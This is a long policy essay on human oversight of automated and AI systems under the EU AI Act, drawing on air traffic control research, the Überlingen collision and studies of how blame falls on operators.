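Human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Overseers are therefore needed partly for problems that better data and design have not removed, and these may be the hardest ones. In NASA's three-hour simulations, the conflicts that the software left to controllers were mostly those with the least warning.

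The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must suspend use of the system if they have reason to think that it may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources, so decisions about how much one person supervises, and for how long, are mostly theirs.

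Article 14 sets a specific checking procedure only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate.

A second check adds less protection when the same thing can mislead both people. Suppose each person would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm 9%. But if two-thirds of each person's errors involved faces so alike that anyone would confirm the match, both would confirm about 21%.

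### Later dates and a softer training duty

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

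The Omnibus also softened the duty on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators said that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

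This change does not affect Article 26, so overseers of high-risk systems will still need the "necessary" competence and training. Until December 2027, though, the weaker literacy duty is the only one of the two in force.

### How the Act reaches air traffic control

The new dates won't directly bind a company that sells separation software to a control centre. Article 2(2) excludes products under certain other EU laws from all of the Act except the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some of the closing articles. Section B of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists these laws. The entry for civil aviation covers only unmanned aircraft and the equipment for controlling them remotely.

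The Act affects control rooms through its amendments to the EU's main aviation law. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, when the Commission writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Article 14. The original Article 108 amended six articles of the aviation law, and the Omnibus amended seven more to fill gaps. All these amendments have applied since 27 July 2026.

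A duty to take requirements into account gives the Commission more freedom than a duty to copy them. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the Commission should consider the particular features of aviation and not interfere with the sector's existing authorities. The amendments set no deadline for the aviation rules, but equivalent rules for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

The duty to assign competent, well-supported overseers is in Article 26, which is part of Section 3, so the Commission doesn't have to consider it. This may matter little for basic competence, because controllers already need a licence. But any protection against overload or fading skills will have to come from aviation rules.

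Under the Omnibus, a component counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Separation software clearly qualifies. A planning tool like the FAA's SMART, if it were sold in Europe to reduce delays, would qualify only if its failure endangered people. Its provider could argue that a failure wouldn't endanger anyone because controllers would deal with any overloaded sector. The provider would then be using human fallback as a reason not to follow the rules on human oversight.

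### EASA's framework for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing the detailed rules. Its outline for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the regulations on controller licensing and air traffic management among those the agency intends to amend. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It expects these specifications to maintain the current level of safety.

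A second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply the general framework to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. But EASA (2026) did not list it among its recent work in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators that September.

EASA divides AI in aviation into four levels. The last column of this table matches them, approximately, to the roles of approver, monitor and standby.

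| EASA level | What the AI does | Closest human role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | None |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or make a decision | Approver |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | Monitor |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Standby |

The rulemaking builds on guidance from March 2024, which covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper. The proposal also explores Level 3 and covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Automated separation with controllers on standby would probably be Level 3, for which EASA's guidance is still a proposal.

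In the conference paper, EASA states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The agency wants people to have a clear and workable role, with attention to training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. If a sector held 36 aircraft and its controller could handle only 18, the role would not be realistic in a sudden software failure. However, the question is only a suggestion for early discussions, and a company could answer it with a description instead of test results.

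The same paper suggests that some AI tools may not need formal qualification if their output is fully and independently checked. A person's approval often won't meet that standard. At triple traffic, participants in Homola's simulation changed only 3% of the software's solutions.

### The required abilities against the evidence

Some evidence supports Article 14's requirement that overseers understand a system's limits. Thackray and Touchstone warned students that their computer aid would miss some conflicts, and these students found almost as many of the missed conflicts as students without an aid. But a provider can explain only the limits it knows about. The UK's flight-planning system, for example, processed more than 15 million plans before one shut it down.

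The evidence is weakest for the requirement that overseers monitor for faults. Controllers readily notice a blank screen, but those in Metzger and Parasuraman's study were worse at detecting a conflict when they had an inaccurate aid than when they had none. Providers can help by designing systems to alert overseers to as many failures as possible. Software can't alert anyone to a conflict it has no means of detecting, so providers should tell deployers which failures will trigger no alert.

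The clause on automation bias may be too narrow. It describes the bias as relying too much on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations. A controller who assumes there is no conflict because the software hasn't shown one is relying on the absence of an output. A regulator could treat an empty conflict list as an output, but a provider that thinks only about bad recommendations may overlook this kind of reliance.

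Awareness may not be enough either. In Sethumadhavan's experiment, even after seeing one failure, people with more automation were still slower to notice another. The students in the 2025 experiment by Griffiths and colleagues did worst when they were busy or tired, and a warning about automation bias wouldn't reduce overseers' workload or fatigue.

Controllers seem able to interpret alerts about traffic they are directing themselves, since Wickens and colleagues found that frequent false alerts did not lead them to ignore true ones. People who have only been supervising know less about the traffic and may need extra tools, such as the measuring line that Bowden and colleagues tested. A provider that supplies such a tool should also give overseers a rule for what to do when its readings conflict with the automation.

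Overseers need the power to override a system, but it helps only if they have time to use it. In the earlier worked example, a controller needs at least 95 seconds' warning to resolve a single conflict. Reversing a decision can be even harder, because a crew may already be turning. To avoid clashes like those in NASA's simulations, overseers need to know what the system has just done and whose instruction takes priority. They can realistically decide not to use the system only if traffic is light enough to handle without it.

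The requirement for a stop button fits air traffic control worst. A centre can switch off its software immediately, but the aircraft keep flying.

But a strict reading of "safe state" could make this the most useful part of Article 14. The provider would have to show how long aircraft would stay clear of each other after the software stopped, and who would separate them after that. That time might be long enough for a controller in full practice to take over but too short for one whose skills have faded, as in the earlier calculation for traffic caps.

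### What the rules leave out

Articles 14 and 26 don't state how quickly an overseer must be able to take over or how much one person may supervise, and they don't require anyone to test a takeover. A company could provide a clear display, a training course and a stop button without checking how people cope when the system fails. HSE's guidance for British process plants is stricter. It requires companies that claim a large reduction in risk from an operator to verify the operator's workload and performance.

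Leaving numbers out of the Act makes sense because the same articles have to cover medical devices, exam marking and border checks, and no single time limit would suit them all. A regulator could also interpret "effective" oversight as oversight that has been shown to work.

Providers could set limits in their instructions. For example, the instructions for separation software might allow one controller to supervise no more than 27 aircraft. Deployers would then have to respect the limit, because Article 26 requires them to use the system as instructed. But a provider has a commercial reason not to volunteer a limit that makes its product less useful.

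More detail should come from harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards organisations. Regulators presume that a provider who follows these standards meets the requirements they cover. The standards are late, which the law firm Cooley calls the main reason for postponing the rules on Annex III systems. The preamble to the Omnibus still described the standards as delayed in July 2026. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

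For systems that people may have to take over within minutes, the standards or guidelines could require surprise takeover tests in a simulator, at the highest workload the provider allows. Proving a very low failure rate would take hundreds of tests, but far fewer could reveal a serious weakness. If controllers failed half of all takeovers, ten tests would almost certainly include a failure.

Outside the EU, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI.

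### Critics of mandatory oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because oversight appears to deal with the flaws. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a democratic say in whether to approve it.

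The evidence from air traffic control supports Green's demand for proof in advance. It supports less strongly the general claim that people can't oversee automation, because participants in several experiments caught most of the failures. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the automation fails, how serious the consequences are and what other protection there is.

Laux and Ruschemeier focus on Article 14's automation-bias clause. It makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer controls many of the causes, such as workload, training and the working environment. They worry that providers will only tell overseers that the bias exists. They think the clause should require measures that reduce the bias, and that harmonised standards should refer to current research and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

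They also warn that overseers may overcorrect by rejecting too many correct outputs. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. An overseer who corrects ten of the mistakes and changes nothing else leaves ten wrong decisions. A more suspicious overseer might correct 18 mistakes but also change 5% of the 980 correct decisions, leaving 51 wrong, compared with 20 if nobody had checked. Some overcorrection is acceptable in air traffic control because an unnecessary climb usually does little harm, but wrongly refusing someone a benefit is more serious.

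Laux and Ruschemeier add that the clause will be hard to enforce. A single bad decision doesn't prove automation bias, because the overseer might have made the same mistake without the AI. An investigator would need a record of many decisions and a way of knowing which were right, but many decisions have no clear right answer. Air traffic control is unusual because centres record the traffic and investigators can measure whether aircraft lost separation.

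The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns deployers in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) not to assume that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. Unless its designers have built in a way to hand over, the system may continue even when its uncertainty is high. Operators may also hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right.

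One of the EDPS's examples shows that enough time doesn't guarantee good oversight. In 2020, the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations. Until there is evidence that a reviewer catches errors, safety engineers could similarly assume that the review does not reduce risk.

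### Why defenders still want a person involved

In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea". Defenders of oversight can accept this and still value it for reasons other than emergency takeovers. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) describe three benefits: people can correct errors and bias, take responsibility for decisions, and respond with empathy to individual circumstances. For example, a teacher who talks to a struggling student may learn that the student has a learning disability or looks after siblings, and can then offer extra time or support.

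Most of these benefits don't require a fast takeover. Someone who challenges a refused welfare claim needs a person who can listen, examine the file and change the decision, but a reply within a week may be soon enough. Article 26 will support such challenges by requiring deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

People can also catch obvious errors, as Thackray and Touchstone's students did with faulty transponders and Badea's participants did with the automation's visible mistakes.

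Corrêa and colleagues recognise that overseers may rely too much on AI, or may lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but still consider the extra safeguard preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. They criticise the Act for having no provisions on oversight by organisations or on how long oversight should last. The outages support their point about organisations, because recovery depended on managers who could stop traffic and engineers who could repair equipment.

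But an extra safeguard can do harm if organisations take more risks because of it. A developer might test a system less thoroughly because a person will review its output, or a control centre might allow more traffic because controllers can take over. Making a person responsible for a decision also has a drawback, since they may take the blame for a failure they couldn't have prevented.

### How far the evidence applies to other AI systems

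Many high-risk systems give people much more time than air traffic control does. Someone reviewing a loan or visa application may have hours or days, so they don't have to take over within two minutes, but they are still prone to automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and even experienced ones were susceptible.

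When an office system breaks down, the main problem may be a backlog, as in the UK flight-planning failure. If a benefits office automated its work and then cut its staff, the remaining staff could be far too slow working by hand. Air traffic managers can at least hold departures, but people who rely on benefits still need money during a delay. Other deployers can pause more easily than a control centre. A bank, for example, could stop accepting loan applications for a day without putting anyone in danger.

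The number of decisions is a greater problem with AI agents, which complete tasks by taking a series of actions. Suppose a group of agents takes 2,000 actions an hour, and a person needs ten seconds to check one. The person can check 360 actions an hour, or 18%. Even if they catch 90% of the harmful actions they check, about 84% of all harmful actions will get through.

A company could use software to select the riskiest actions for review, but reviewers might then stop looking for problems elsewhere, much as participants in the 2025 experiment by Bowden and colleagues seemed to rely on highlighting. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the actions the software did not select, to see how often it misses harmful ones.

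Overseers in other fields may also find it harder to check an AI system's decisions. A controller can use position, height and speed to judge whether the software has missed a conflict, and soon sees whether the aircraft stayed apart. A recruiter who accepts an AI system's advice to reject a candidate will probably never learn how well that person would have done the job. So the recruiter gets little chance to learn the system's limits from experience, and the employer can't easily measure how many of the system's mistakes the recruiter misses.

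Few of these overseers will have anything like a controller's training. Article 26 requires the "necessary" competence without defining it, so one employer might provide a short course while another requires months of supervised practice. Employers could at least test reviewers by adding cases with known errors to their normal work. This test suits Annex III systems that allow days for each decision, because the employer can correct any missed error before it affects anyone.

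## Who is blamed when the fallback fails

The last person who could have prevented an accident is usually easy to identify. The managers who set the staffing levels and the engineers who designed the software made their decisions months or years earlier. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that blame tends to fall on the operator even when the operator had little control over what happened. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

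Elish writes about how the press, the public and official reports assign responsibility, and leaves legal liability aside. Her description closely fits the human fallback for an automated system. That person is officially in charge, but the software does most of the work, and they may have only seconds to act when it fails.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and judged it from a tank that stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

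Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made mistakes, but managers had known about problems with the pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Designers had also left out a reading the operators needed. A presidential commission described these wider problems but still wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident.

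Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the nose was very high, the computer rejected the sensor reading and the stall warning stopped. The warning sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

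Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and nobody certifies the autopilot and the pilot together. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

Unlike ordinary scapegoating, which is deliberate, a moral crumple zone can form without anybody intending it, because the rules already treat the machine as sound and the person as responsible. American regulations, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. An honest investigator who applies such rules may still blame the operator.

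Operators are not always blamed when automation fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and a New York Times headline blamed a "Computer Mistake". Elish suggests this was because the machine had plainly not done what its designers intended, the technician had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, and the overdoses became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are therefore more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public, and when they seem to have had a chance to stop it. Both conditions would usually hold for a controller after a collision.

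The Air France case also leaves Elish's argument open to dispute, because she accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. In one sense, then, they did have control. She replies that years of monitoring automation had left the two junior pilots unprepared to use that control. Whether they deserved the blame depends on whether control means only having the physical means to prevent an accident or also having a realistic chance of using them. The second meaning is fairer, because an airline or a control centre largely decides how much practice its staff get.

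### What mock jurors decide

Elish chose well-known accidents, so her cases can't show how common the pattern is. Joseph Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, tested it on jury-eligible Americans recruited online. In his first experiment, 30 participants read 16 short reports of accidents involving a self-driving car. In each one, the AI had told the human driver to take over before the crash. The reports varied in how often the driver got to drive, how difficult the situation was and how long the driver had been in control.

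Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0, "definitely the human driver", to 100, "definitely the AI", with 50 meaning equal fault. Two more groups of 30 read the same reports but compared the driver with the AI's developers or the company that created it.

Avery then used a bail hearing instead of the car. In this scenario, a judge followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man spent a long time in jail, the charges were dropped, and auditors suspected racial bias. Half of the 130 participants read that an AI had made the recommendation, and the other half read that a human expert had.

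| Person who received the handoff | Other party on the scale | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | AI | 12.5 |
| Driver | AI's developers | 12.5 |
| Driver | Company that created the AI | 15.4 |
| Judge | AI | 37.6 |
| Judge | Human expert | 46.8 |

The scores for the car were more than two standard deviations below the midpoint. No version of the accident had an average above 37. Avery calls this pattern "fumble bias", and he found it again when he asked another 35 people about blame, legal liability and several kinds of causation instead of fault.

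He explains it by the moral capacity that people see in each party. Participants rated the judge's at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18. If people look for somebody who could have done wrong, an AI is a poor candidate, and its developers are distant and numerous. However, this part of the evidence is only correlational, and an AI differs from a human expert in other ways that could affect blame.

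Some of the blame in the car experiment may be justified. In some reports, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, and it is reasonable to hold such a driver mainly responsible. The experiment also had no version in which one person handed the car to another. The bail experiment did compare a machine with a person, and the machine's involvement shifted the score by 9 points, or 0.41 standard deviations. This is the better estimate of how much extra blame people receive because the other party was a machine. It is much smaller than the car results suggest, and it comes from a case in which the judge had time to think and made the final decision.

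The bias may also be correctable. In a further experiment with 80 people, half read an explanation of why people perform poorly after a machine hands over control to them. Their average score was 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the other half. The explanation was one-sided, though, and stated clearly that such handoffs set people up to fail. In a real trial, the manufacturer's lawyers would call their own experts, and jurors would hear detailed evidence and discuss it with one another.

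Edmond Awad and colleagues had already found a similar but more limited pattern in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). Their participants read about a pedestrian killed by a car that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one of the two made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made errors, participants put less blame on the machine. This matters for human fallback because a failed takeover usually involves errors by both.

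Real cases are mixed too. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third at fault and the driver two-thirds at fault for a fatal crash that happened with Tesla's Autopilot on. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

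### The Überlingen collision

A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over the German town of Überlingen on the night of 1 July 2002. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace under an agreement with Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, shows that many earlier decisions shaped the last few minutes before the collision.

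The Zurich centre had once rostered three controllers at night, so that two could work while the third took a break. Staff shortages had reduced the number to two, but controllers kept taking long breaks. Managers at Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the centre, knew that this left one person in charge of all the traffic and tolerated it. About 20 minutes before the collision, the second controller went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance.

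Technicians were working on the centre's systems at the same time. They had put the radar into a fallback mode, which removed the visual conflict alert and raised the minimum separation from 5 nautical miles to 7. The controller didn't know the visual alert was off. The technicians had also disconnected the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system had a fault. Written instructions about the work did not explain how it would affect the controllers, who in any case had not read them. A system manager and a technical expert were in the room and could have helped, but the controller did not know what their jobs were that night.

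Then a delayed Airbus approached Friedrichshafen airport. To guide it in, the controller had to move between two workstations, each with its own radio frequency and radar scale. He also tried repeatedly to call the airport on the faulty phone system. Meanwhile, the Boeing and the Tupolev were approaching each other at right angles.

| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes 21 seconds | The Tupolev's crew call Zurich at about 36,000 feet, the height the Boeing has just reached. The aircraft are 64 nautical miles apart. |
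| 2 minutes 8 seconds | A conflict alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, Germany. Staff there try 11 times to phone Zurich. |
| 1 minute 43 seconds | The last chance to preserve the required separation with a normal descent passes. |
| 43 seconds | The Zurich controller notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 seconds | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
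| 32 seconds | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody hears it. |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev. |
| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending because of TCAS. The controller doesn't hear them. |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The controller saw the Tupolev descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so it did not yet show that the Boeing was descending too.

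Either protection would probably have worked alone. EUROCONTROL simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. But international rules were not clear enough that TCAS had priority. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. Its crew had never practised responding to TCAS in a simulator.

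In May 2001, the year before the collision, the same controller was working alone when two aircraft came too close. Swiss investigators partly attributed the incident to the lack of a second controller. The company spoke to him for 30 minutes and added a distance scale to the radar displays, but it still let controllers work alone at night. The new scale was among the features missing in fallback mode on the night of the collision.

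### What happened to the controller and his managers

On 24 February 2004, Vitaly Kaloyev, whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev, went to the home of the controller, 36-year-old Peter Nielsen, near Zurich and stabbed him to death. A Swiss court convicted Kaloyev of the killing the following year.

The BFU published its report three months after Nielsen's death. It listed his late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending as immediate causes. It also listed systemic causes: the rules on TCAS were unclear, and management had failed to keep the workstations staffed at night and had long tolerated controllers working alone.

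News coverage of the report differed in whose blame it emphasised. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* mentioned only individuals in its headline, although its first sentence said that Skyguide was partly to blame. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* said that Skyguide was the most widely criticised party and that it accepted criticism of its training and safety management. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident* (2004), the Swiss government apologised to Russia's president and acknowledged that people in Switzerland had made some of the errors.

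In September 2007, a court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide. Three received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine. The court acquitted four other employees.

The case supports Elish in some respects. One man made the last visible mistake in a system that other people had weakened, and a grieving father held him personally responsible. The Swissinfo headline also resembles those she collected about Three Mile Island.

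But the official response doesn't fit her pattern well. The investigators devoted much of their report to the organisation, the government apologised and the court convicted managers. The convictions are weaker evidence against Elish than they seem, because the controller was dead and could not stand trial. Had he lived, the court might have convicted him too, and prosecutors might have pursued the managers less hard.

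Überlingen also differs from a failed takeover of automated separation because the controller had been directing both aircraft himself. A controller who stepped in only when automation failed would probably have had less control than he did, so there would be a stronger case for looking beyond that person when assigning blame.

### Just culture and its limits

The BFU found that some Zurich controllers distrusted the company's internal safety reporting system because they thought managers might use the reports to punish them. As a result, the system did not work as a confidential way to learn of errors. Fear of blame can therefore make accidents more likely, because managers don't hear about the near misses that precede them.

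Aviation's answer is "just culture", which EU Regulation 376/2014 defines. Under it, organisations don't punish front-line staff or others for actions, omissions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but they don't tolerate gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts. The regulation also requires staff such as pilots and controllers to report certain safety events, and limits how employers and authorities may use the reports against them.

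The definition could protect controllers whose skills have faded. If a centre lets a controller supervise automation for years with little manual practice, a clumsy takeover may be what anyone would expect from that experience and training. The centre would then struggle to justify punishing the controller.

Controllers' legal protection is weakest after a serious accident. EU countries should not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because somebody reported it, but this rule is subject to national criminal law. Prosecutors also don't need a report to learn about a collision. They can open a case for negligent homicide, and a judge then decides whether the controller's mistake was serious enough to be a crime. Because the judge knows that a collision followed, a missed warning can look more obvious than it was.

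The just culture regulation covers only civil aviation, so it doesn't protect a benefits officer or a recruiter who oversees an AI system. They have to rely on general employment law or their employer's own policy.

### Who pays when software is defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could move some of the financial responsibility to software companies. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury or certain other kinds of damage have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant has shown that they are likely.

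Under one provision, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim by showing that a third party's mistake also contributed to the harm. Suppose defective separation software misses a conflict, the controller should have noticed it but doesn't, and a court sets a passenger's damages at €1 million. The software company would be liable to the passenger for the full amount.

The company could still try to recover some of the money from the control centre under national law, which would give its lawyers a reason to stress the controller's mistake. The directive also does not affect whether the centre dismisses the controller or whether prosecutors bring charges.

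Much will depend on what courts regard as a defect. Under the directive, the test is what safety people are entitled to expect from a product, given its foreseeable use. A claimant could argue that software is defective if its safety depends on a takeover that most controllers could not manage. Avery describes a similar principle in influential American product liability guidance, under which a manufacturer can't rely on a warning if a reasonable design change would remove a significant risk. But he notes that constantly demanding a driver's attention would defeat much of the purpose of automation.

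A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over negligence in developing or using AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the negligence had led to the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still mostly governs negligence claims against organisations that use AI, such as control centres.

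Even that proposal did not aim to cover damage that a person caused after merely taking an AI system's advice into account. Approvers are in this position. A company might therefore design its system to advise rather than act, partly so that somebody else makes the legally important decision.

### Whether a named overseer can refuse

The AI Act's human-oversight rules could shift blame toward the human overseer or away from them. The Act sets no fines for the individual who oversees a system, but naming an overseer gives an employer or a prosecutor a person to investigate first. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the logs must record who verified each match. These logs can show that a person clicked "confirm", but may not show how many other cases were waiting or how little time the person had.

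An overseer who has to supervise too much could cite the deployer's duty of support under Article 26 when asking for a lower workload. If the deployer refused and an accident followed, a written record of the request would make it harder to blame the overseer alone.

However, the Act doesn't create an explicit right to refuse unsafe oversight work. It extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but reporting a breach is different from declining to start a shift. For controllers, any right to refuse would have to come from aviation rules, employment law or an agreement with their employer.

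Überlingen shows why formal authority to refuse may not be enough. A technician asked the controller for permission to switch off the main telephone system, and the controller refused because he needed it. A few minutes later, the system manager who was about to go off duty asked again, saying that the system would be back in about 15 minutes and that the backup was available. The controller agreed. Neither of them knew that the backup was faulty, so the controller lacked the information he needed to see that he should refuse again.

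Refusal is a real option only if the overseer knows what has stopped working and what workload the system's designers assumed. The organisation also needs a plan for what happens after a refusal, such as calling in a second controller or limiting traffic. Without a plan, refusing passes the problem to a colleague, which most people will hesitate to do.

### When a professional deserves the blame

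Trained professionals have to bear some responsibility. Controllers are licensed and paid to do work on which lives depend. If an organisation excused every mistake because the system was complex, careless staff would have less reason to improve, and victims' families might find no one to answer for what happened. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because a machine can't be accountable to society in the same way.

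The BFU thought the Zurich controller could have handled three aircraft safely, and that the radar was good enough for safe operations even in fallback mode. For more than three minutes after the Tupolev's first call, an ordinary instruction from him would have kept the aircraft apart. But the BFU also concluded that he was not in a position to carry out all his tasks safely, and it saw no reason to doubt his general competence.

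These findings are compatible because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. A manager is no less responsible because a controller also made a mistake. It's more useful to ask what each person could realistically have changed than to divide the blame between them.

| What contributed to the collision | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| One controller working alone at night | Skyguide's managers |
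| No visual alert, and no clear notice that it was off | The people who planned the maintenance |
| Unclear rules on the priority of TCAS | International and national regulators, the manufacturer and the airline |
| Two aircraft at the same height, unnoticed for several minutes | The controller |
| Continuing to descend against TCAS | The Tupolev's crew |

Elish and Avery both object to blaming operators more than their actual control warrants, and the BFU's list of causes follows a similar logic. Laux and Ruschemeier apply the idea to organisations when they criticise the AI Act's automation-bias clause.

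Someone taking over from automation has real control only if they have a sign that something is wrong, enough time to act, working equipment, recent practice and the authority to intervene. A controller who has all of these but ignores a clear alert for two minutes while watching a film deserves blame. If the controller has only supervised for months and then gets 40 seconds' warning of a conflict, they lack at least the time and the recent practice.

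Investigators can check this judgement by asking whether a colleague with the same training and information would probably have done the same, which safety specialists call the substitution test. Hindsight can bias the answer if investigators have to imagine it, but surprise takeover tests in a simulator would provide evidence. If 9 out of 20 comparable controllers fail the same simulator test, one controller's failure in service is weak evidence about that person's competence or care, and much stronger evidence about the organisation that relied on the takeover, especially if its managers had seen the results.
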